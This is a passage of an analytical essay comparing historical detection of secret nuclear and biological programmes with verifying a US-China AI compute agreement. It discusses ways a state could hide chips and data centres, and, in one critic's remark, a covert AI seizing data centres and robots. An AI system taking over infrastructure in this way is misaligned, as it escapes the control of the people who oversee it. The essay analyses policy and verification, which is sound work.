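Iraq planned to install 70 separators at Tarmiya, and eight were working when the war began. At full capacity, all 70 could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. But Iraq declared that it had produced only about 600 grams of uranium there, at a concentration far too low for a weapon, and Davis and Kay did not know whether the full set would have worked as designed. Iraq had also imported much better materials than the centrifuges it handed over seemed to need, so they thought a hidden centrifuge plant might remain, though nobody ever found one.

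### The false alarm of 2002 and 2003

The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. Much of the biological case came from an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made them up.

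Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) reported that outside experts were also worried that Iraq had never given up two completed bomb designs, which high-ranking defectors had described after the inspections ended. UN inspectors returned that November and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led team, first under the same David Kay, then searched for more than a year. It found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

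The surprise of 1991 probably contributed to this mistake. Analysts had learned that Iraq could hide a factory, so they could explain an unsuccessful search as good hiding. Suppose that an analyst is 80% sure that a programme exists and thinks inspectors would have a 70% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to 1

and the analyst should now be only about 55% sure. But if he thinks the programme is so well hidden that inspectors would have just a 10% chance, the odds fall only to 3.6 to 1, and he remains 78% sure. The same search then tells him almost nothing, however honestly he reasons.

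Fear of a rival had misled the Americans before. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Allies worried about a German bomb until a mission to Europe in 1944 found that Germany was nowhere near one. They had been racing partly against a programme that barely existed. Germany, meanwhile, failed to notice the Allied bomb programme.

### Natanz and Fordow

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak behind front companies. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) reports that the United States had briefed the IAEA almost three months earlier, and that several countries had warned the agency about undeclared nuclear work since the early 1990s.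 Many accounts still credit the group with discovering Natanz.

Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, uses press reports to reconstruct how Natanz was exposed. American agencies had suspected the site for about a year, based on satellite images of two enormous holes and on information about Iran's purchases. They gave the coordinates to the IAEA, whose staff bought commercial images. The exiles then got the location right but said the plant would make nuclear fuel. In December, a research group correctly identified it as a centrifuge plant, which would enrich uranium. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the exiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the exiles got their information from Israeli intelligence.

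American agencies may also have had an informant. Lewis cites a book which says that in the 1990s they recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. If so, the agencies had a source among the suppliers before they knew about the building. Iran later admitted that its centrifuge research had begun in 1985, so it had hidden at least part of that work from inspectors for about 17 years.

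After the announcement, Iran had to let inspectors into Natanz. The IAEA's governing board still took more than two years to declare that Iran had broken its obligations. Gerami and Goldschmidt attribute the delay partly to divisions over the war in Iraq.

Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, became public on 25 September 2009. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to be useful for power stations but enough to make material for a bomb or two a year. In a White House briefing that day, officials said they had known about the plant "for several years". They had kept quiet because a half-built underground hall could have many uses, and they wanted to wait until this one could only be an enrichment plant. Then Iran found out that the plant was no longer secret and sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about a new plant. The United States, Britain and France briefed the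 agency within days.

These officials had an interest in looking well informed. IPS, a news agency, points out that American agencies judged in a 2007 estimate that Iran had probably not restarted any secret enrichment by the middle of that year, and that they were watching the Fordow site, near Qom, along with many others because of its tunnels. The officials said their case had become very strong only in the previous few months. Most likely the agencies had noticed the site years earlier but became sure of its purpose only in 2009.

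### Comparing the discoveries

| Programme | Size | How long hidden | Cover | What rivals had first | What revealed it | How sure rivals then were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, seen from Germany | About 130,000 people at peak | Three years | Vague budget lines, remote sites, censorship | Rumours | The American announcement | Disbelieving, then convinced within a day |
| Manhattan Project, seen from the Soviet Union | The same | Hardly at all | The same | Reports from London, missing scientific papers | Volunteers inside the project | Very, since several sources agreed |
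| Biopreparat | Over 40 sites, at least several thousand people | About 15 years | Civilian drug agency | The Sverdlovsk outbreak | Pasechnik | Fairly, and more so after Alibek |
| Iraq before 1991 | About 27,000 people | About nine years | Inspected reactor site, ordinary parts | Images that analysts misread | A defector and inspectors | Very, once they had the documents |
| Natanz | About 8,000 centrifuges by 2009 | Earlier research about 17 years, the site much less | Front companies | Images and purchases | An exile group, after American briefings | Fairly, until inspectors confirmed it |
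| Fordow | Room for 3,000 centrifuges | From the public, several years | Tunnels in a mountain | Images and undisclosed intelligence | Iran's letter and the allied announcement | Very, by their own account |

Insiders were decisive in revealing the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union and in exposing Biopreparat and Iraq's programme, although in Iraq they would have achieved less without inspectors who could enter buildings. Images helped most when analysts already knew what to look for. At Tarmiya, analysts had good images but misinterpreted them.

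### Programmes that nobody found

Such a table can't show what share of secret programmes rivals detect, because of what statisticians call a selection problem. It leaves out any programme that nobody ever found, and nobody knows how many of those there are. If five programmes were found, the detection rate is 100% if none were missed but 50% if another five are still secret, and the table would look the same either way.

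It also distorts how long detection seems to take. Suppose that ten programmes start in the same year and that rivals have a 10% chance of finding each one in any given year. On average, a programme would stay hidden for ten years. After ten years, rivals would have found six or seven, in an average of about 4.6 years. A historian who knew only about these would think detection took less than half as long as it really does.

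Some secret programmes become known only because a government chooses to disclose them. In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that his country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Other states had long suspected a weapons programme, but without his announcement they might never have known how far it got.

The record is also incomplete because an intelligence service that finds a programme may tell nobody. The allies might have kept quiet about Fordow for longer if Iran hadn't learned that the site was no longer secret. The officials at the briefing declined to say how many other secret sites Iran had. Defectors may also seem more important than they were, since they write memoirs while successful intercepts tend to stay classified.

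Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it guessed that about a quarter of smuggled chips become known. There is even less evidence for secret state programmes, and the few known cases come from different decades, with different satellites and treaties. These cases are better evidence of how secret programmes can be discovered than of how often they are.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In one respect, a covert AI project should be easier to notice than Iraq's programme was. Iraq built its separators from parts that any laboratory could buy, whereas 100,000 leading AI chips have to come, directly or through smugglers, from one of a few companies that keep sales records. But Iraq also obtained export-controlled special steel and machine tools for its centrifuges, and smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China.

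Oak Ridge and Tarmiya each needed about as much electricity as a large AI data centre. A mistake like the one at Tarmiya is less likely today because analysts know what a data centre looks like, whereas almost nobody in 1990 was looking for rooms full of magnets.

Once the allies knew that Fordow, the secret enrichment plant under a mountain, was for centrifuges, its size and secrecy were enough to make the case against it, because such a plant has few ordinary uses. A large data centre is harder to judge, since it might just as well be serving a bank, a video company or a tax office. Biopreparat is the closer comparison, because its equipment could have made vaccines and it took an insider to explain what the buildings were for. Proposals for AI agreements therefore often include checks on what chips are doing as well as where they are.

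Nuclear and biological work also leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium years later by wiping a wall with a cloth, and the anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk killed people. Iraq had to truck magnets weighing over 50 tons past foreign cameras. An AI training run leaves less evidence, because it gives off heat only while it is running and its product is a computer file. The developer can delete the logs in an afternoon, and the remaining chips don't prove what they were used for.

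The most important difference from these programmes may be that an AI model can be copied. Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to make the material for it, which took until 1949. The parameters of an AI model are the finished product. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion of them, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. A single insider could therefore take a copy of a secret model, and the copy would also prove that the model exists. A state that stole one would need chips to run it but could skip the frontier training run, which would leave its rivals much less to detect.

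An AI project also needs fewer people who understand it. DeepSeek had about 150 employees when SemiAnalysis described it, while Biopreparat had thousands of scientists. Many more people would build the data centres and install the chips, but like most workers at Oak Ridge, they wouldn't need to know the purpose. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have fewer people to recruit, although each of them would know more. A drop in publications, which alerted Flerov, would also be harder to notice, because the leading American AI developers already publish little about how they train their models.

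The speed of AI development also helps those concealing it. The Western allies watched Fordow for several years before they were sure enough to announce it, and they could wait because the plant wasn't yet operating. xAI had its first Memphis data centre running within months, and a frontier training run takes a few months more. If an intelligence service took as long to identify a secret data centre as it did to identify Fordow, the model being trained there would probably already be finished.

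## A modelled covert project under a US-China agreement

An intelligence service would have much longer to find a covert AI project if the project had few chips and needed years to finish. An agreement between the United States and China could create these conditions by putting nearly all of the world's AI chips under inspection. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, works through such an agreement year by year. *AI 2040* calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15%.

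In the scenario, the United States proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Both countries stop new training while they count their chips, then let AI advance under a shared ceiling. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and wait until 2040 to develop superintelligence, AI that outperforms those experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both cheat as much as they can. Designing it therefore required an estimate of how much China could hide.

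### Counting the chips

The count starts with the largest owners. In Hamamoto's summary, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) declare their purchases, and chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales. Analysts in many countries review the lists, and the US and China send inspectors to each other's sites. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100e.

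About 1% of chip sales still can't be traced to a known location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of the missing capacity. To find the rest, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments do their part competently. A reader of the supplement gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

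The covert project in the story itself has less computing capacity. In an online discussion, a co-author from the AI Futures Project put it at about 500,000 H100e, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Hidden capacity | Share of 200 million H100e | Origin of the figure | Time for a training run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | Low end of the interval | 72 days |
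| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | The scenario | 29 days |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | The median, according to a reader | 10 days |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | High end of the interval | 5 days |

The last column assumes that all the chips train one model at 40% utilisation. The shares depend on the world total, which is a guess about 2029. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the world total, for example, that total is 280 million H100e, and the scenario's covert project has 0.18% of it instead of 0.25%.

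Astral Codex Ten instead says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the interval. But the untraced chips would have many owners, and some would be scrap, so a single government could not collect them all.

"Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard. American analysts might notice missing chips or an odd building and still be unable to prove a violation, as with the underground hall at Fordow. The estimate therefore measures how much China could hide without the US being able to prove it, rather than without arousing suspicion.

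### A small share of a very large total

Even the low end of the interval would be enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about ten weeks. The scenario's 500,000 H100e is more than two-thirds of the capacity of today's largest known AI data centre, at New Carlisle. It is a small share of world capacity only because the scenario expects the total to reach 200 million H100e by 2029. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled made up about 3% of world capacity at the end of 2025, but would be only 0.33% of that 2029 total.

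The diversion would also be a much larger share of China's computing capacity than of the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it had the same share in 2029, it would own 18 million H100e. Hiding 500,000 would take nearly 3% of the country's chips away from companies that wanted them, and hiding 1.5 million would take more than 8%. Those companies would notice, although they might not be free to complain.

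One reader objected that even the median estimate might be far too much computing power to leave unmonitored. By a common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. If somebody found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as a brain, 1.5 million H100e could in principle run more than a million such minds. Current methods are far less efficient, but a ten-year agreement has to allow for better ones.

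### Why the covert project takes until the 2040s

Another reader was baffled by the covert project's slow progress in the scenario and asked why it would take more than ten years to do one year's work. Without a deal, the race would produce superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes full effect, but the covert project seemed to need until about 2044.

The reply was that progress depends heavily on compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would have been used for AI research and development, and the covert project has one two-hundredth of that amount. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do one year's work. The scenario therefore depends on extra chips bringing diminishing returns, which they probably do because researchers run their most promising experiments first.

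A square-root rule shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. The covert project would then need

√(100,000,000 ÷ 500,000) ≈ 14 years

This is close to the scenario's date, though the rule is only an illustration and the scenario may use a different one. With the median of 1.5 million H100e, the same rule gives about eight years, and with 2.8 million it gives six. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade, a more optimistic estimate than the square-root rule gives.

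The chips may not last that long either. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought that most would fail after about five years of use. This may be too pessimistic, but even if only a tenth failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 H100e would have about 175,000 left after ten years. It would need replacements from factories that both governments were inspecting.

### Hiding the chips, the sites and the staff

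The 1.5 million H100e figure is what China might have when the deal begins. It does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later, which depends on how the project obtained its chips, how many sites it uses, how many people know about it, and how long it runs.

Nvidia's sales records would help account for imported chips, but the Chinese government controls the records of factories in China. A factory that gets 50 working chips from each silicon wafer could hide a tenth of its output by reporting 45 and blaming the difference on defects. Inspectors who arrived later would have to estimate past production from the number of wafers, the machine settings and any rejected chips that had been kept. A year's warning before the deal would give the factory time to make the records agree.

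Large sites are harder to hide. At the 1.3 kW per chip used earlier, 500,000 H100s would draw 650 MW, though the more efficient chips of 2029 should need less. The state could divide this load among 65 sites of 10 MW each, about the size at which Clymer's program began to miss data centres. Each site would be less conspicuous, but there would be more of them to find. If a foreign service had a 2% chance per year of finding each site, independently, it would have a 73% chance of finding at least one in the first year. With a 0.5% chance per site, this falls to 28%.

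Staff would have longer to talk than in most of the historical cases. Suppose each of the 65 sites needs 20 technicians and 200 researchers use the chips, for a total of 1,500 people. At the invented rate from the section on state secrecy, one insider in 5,000 talking each year, the chance of a leak is 26% in a single year and 95% over ten years. If the threat of prison made people only one-fifth as likely to talk, the ten-year chance would still be about 45%. Most technicians might not know what the chips were for, but they would know about an undeclared data centre, and its existence alone would break the agreement.

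The plan's compute limits and its informants support each other. A project with fewer chips takes more years, and each additional year gives someone another chance to reveal it. Today, a developer without such limits can finish sooner, which leaves less time for the project to be exposed.

An author of the scenario said that by 2040 the two governments would be very confident that no covert project existed, because of better technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing its contents. The AI Futures Project put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three in a world that paused AI at the level of top experts. Without them, the authors would still expect someone to find a project this large, but they would be less sure.

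### What an agreement would let foreigners check

A rival that suspected a covert data hall on a military base could photograph the cooling equipment and try to recruit a technician. Under an agreement, it could also ask for the purchase records, count the chips at declared sites, interview employees and request a visit to the base. Its intelligence service would then have some of the powers of a domestic regulator, but it couldn't send police to force entry if the base refused the visit.

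Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the traffic on a data centre's cables, sensors that measure physical signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technical devices don't exist yet or still need to be tested against people trying to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access could often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could walk through a data centre and question its engineers instead of relying on chips that report their own activity.

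Several independent layers could be much stronger than any one alone. If each of the six missed half of all violations, together they would miss about 1.6%. But most of the technical layers help only at sites inspectors already know about, because someone has to install the devices. A hidden hall would mainly have to escape whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Three independent layers with the same error rate would miss 12.5%, and these three may not be fully independent, since an informant too frightened to call a hotline may also be too frightened to talk in an interview.

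Much also depends on how honest the host state is.

| Measure | What it adds | How far it depends on the host state's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A list of chips and sites to check | Almost entirely, until someone compares them with other records |
| Tracing of chip sales | The number of chips that should exist | Little for imported chips, a good deal for chips the host makes |
| Inspections of declared sites | A count of real, working chips | The host must admit inspectors and show them the whole site |
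| Inspections of suspect sites | A test of an intelligence lead | The host can refuse or delay a visit |
| Security features in chips | The chip's location or the work it does | Little if the designer is foreign and the chip resists tampering; much more otherwise |
| Cable monitors and power sensors | A check on work at known sites | Little, if inspectors install and guard the equipment |
| Interviews | Purpose, staffing and unexplained absences | The host can coach staff or threaten their families |
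| Whistleblower programmes | Sites that nobody has declared | The host can jail informants, so they may need a way out of the country |
| National intelligence | Leads on undeclared sites | None |

A host state's refusal of a visit is some evidence of a violation, but not proof, because the state may have other secrets to protect at a military base. Governments may also hesitate to demand a visit that could embarrass them if it found nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

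A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would set much stricter limits than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the text of the treaty, which is meant to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, and describes ways to find existing chips. States would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor their use. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 500 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A cluster at Plan A's accounting threshold of 2,800 H100e could complete the same run in under three years.

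A limit that low makes an unregistered server room a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to show what the chips were doing. It also gives them more places to search, and a cheat could try to train one model across many groups of 16 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft did not adequately address this method. The draft also bans some AI research and might place auditors inside the organisations most likely to do it. Its designers expect some cheating, but not enough for a serious attempt at superintelligence. Punishments would range from sanctions to the destruction of data centres.

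Plan A's rules are also vulnerable to cheating inside declared sites. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion pointed to a footnote in which Plan A concedes that a cheater could hide research inside messages that inspectors were monitoring. Inspectors could miss this research even if they counted every chip correctly. The plan aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of total compute has been verified, but the critic noted that it has no comparable figure for how much forbidden research could pass through the monitored channels.

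### Published algorithms help the covert project too

Plan A would make almost all AI research public so that rival companies and outside experts could spot dangerous methods or a model secretly trained to serve its makers. The covert project could read the same papers. It would need to hide its chips and staff, but it could rely on published work for much of its research.

The plan is meant to limit this damage by slowing the discovery of better algorithms, so that AI improves mainly because declared data centres get more chips. In the plan, world computing capacity reaches 60 billion H100e by 2034. A covert project that still had 500,000 H100e would then have less than 0.001% of the total. Everyone else could run far more AIs and would presumably be far better able to defend themselves.

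Whether this works depends on how much the two governments can slow algorithmic progress. According to research cited earlier, improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, five years of published research would make 500,000 H100e as useful as about 50 million are today. At half the pace, they would be as useful as about 5 million, and at a quarter of it, about 1.6 million.

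One critic doubted that regulators could do much better than halve the pace of progress. In his hypothetical example, a lenient regulator lets an Indian company publish a vague paper about a small improvement. American officials are busy with complaints about biased models and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the improvement, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. He argued that governments are much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

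In reply to a similar point, the AI Futures Project called the weaker incentive a benefit, because a company that has to publish its discoveries gains less from them and will spend less on research. Others doubted this, because publication attracts researchers and a company can still profit from being first. One podcast host said that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, found their objection persuasive and agreed that regulation would have to provide most of the slowdown. The covert-project estimate therefore depends on regulators being good at judging research papers as well as counting chips.

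Another critic wanted the opposite policy, in which only researchers with security clearances could learn about advanced methods. American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, but nobody would publish. A third participant asked what would happen if those laboratories found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, since both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. The critic agreed that this would be very bad and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

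Some critics would go further and destroy the factories and machines that make AI chips. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but could make a hidden cluster more valuable. A state gains little strategic advantage from 100,000 secret chips when there are billions elsewhere, but if everyone else had given up AI, they might let it finish first after years of secret work. One critic answered that a covert AI could seize part of the vast network of data centres and robots that would exist under Plan A, whereas without that network it would have to build an army where others could see it. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and the author said that the project's own models did not settle the question.

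### If the deal starts too late

The estimate covers a diversion that begins one year before the deal. In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, so Beijing might see an agreement coming more than a year ahead. More time would let it build sites under another pretext and train technicians who never appear on a company's payroll. But chips hidden much earlier would be older and slower, and the world's total computing power would grow in the meantime, so an extra year would not necessarily give the project a larger share of it.

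How capable AI is when the deal begins may matter more. If the covert team starts with models that can already do much of its research, it needs fewer people and may need much less time. One author wrote that covert projects are far more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development. He thought the plan would work well if it began, as in the scenario, a year before AI could fully automate programming, and even better if it began earlier.

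That leaves little room for error about dates. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and one of the scenario's authors, expects AI to advance somewhat faster than the scenario shows. If he is right, a deal signed in 2029 could come after the point when his colleague starts to worry. International agreements also take time to negotiate, and a reader who thought superintelligence possible by 2030 said a pause within two years would be a political miracle.

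The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the estimate a good deal. By the time Kokotajlo appeared on Lawfare's podcast, he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. No government has ever tried to hide AI chips from inspectors under a treaty, so the interval of 0.1 to 1.4% is best read as the range a small group of informed people considered plausible.

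### Threatening to sabotage a project that might be hidden

Plan A relies partly on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia the roles would be reversed. A government that openly left the agreement would therefore lose much of its computing capacity. But the threat doesn't affect chips in a secret hall, so it can't replace the search for them.

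Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a broader form of deterrence in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might hack the training run to spoil the model or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The three argue that the major powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

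The threat works only if rivals can see the project. They have to notice it, recognise it as a bid for dominance while there is still time, and know where to attack. If a state has a chance *p* of being caught, it loses by cheating on average when

*p* × loss if caught > (1 − *p*) × gain if not caught

One critic of Plan A thought spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding a covert project if both powers took the danger seriously. At 70%, a loss from getting caught only about 43% as large as the gain from succeeding would be enough to deter a state. At 20%, the loss would have to be four times as large as the gain, and a state might consider superintelligence valuable enough to risk that.

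Deterrence is therefore more stable when governments can see each other's AI projects, so an inspection agreement could help even governments that intended to rely on threats. A co-author of the MAIM proposal told the AI Futures Project that a third of the original discussion of MAIM was about verification.

A common criticism of MAIM is that AI improves gradually and largely out of sight, so a government may not know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a model that has just become good enough to do research looks much the same from outside as the one before it. A government could attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial project, or wait for certainty and act too late. Defenders reply that spies and hackers can get inside AI companies, which employ many people and are hard to secure, and that rivals could announce in advance which steps they would treat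 as a bid for dominance. That reply is more convincing for a company with thousands of employees than for a few hundred cleared researchers on a military base.

A critic of Plan A also doubted that governments would carry out the threat. Some Americans seriously argued for a preventive attack on the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never launched one. He expected governments to cheat quietly, staying just below the level at which a rival would retaliate. His proposed remedy was verification that improves as quickly as AI does, probably with AI's help. Plan A includes work on such verification.

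Another participant thought that two governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to cheat. Someone replied that each could still gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allowed, and that if both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. The participant who expected compliance answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.
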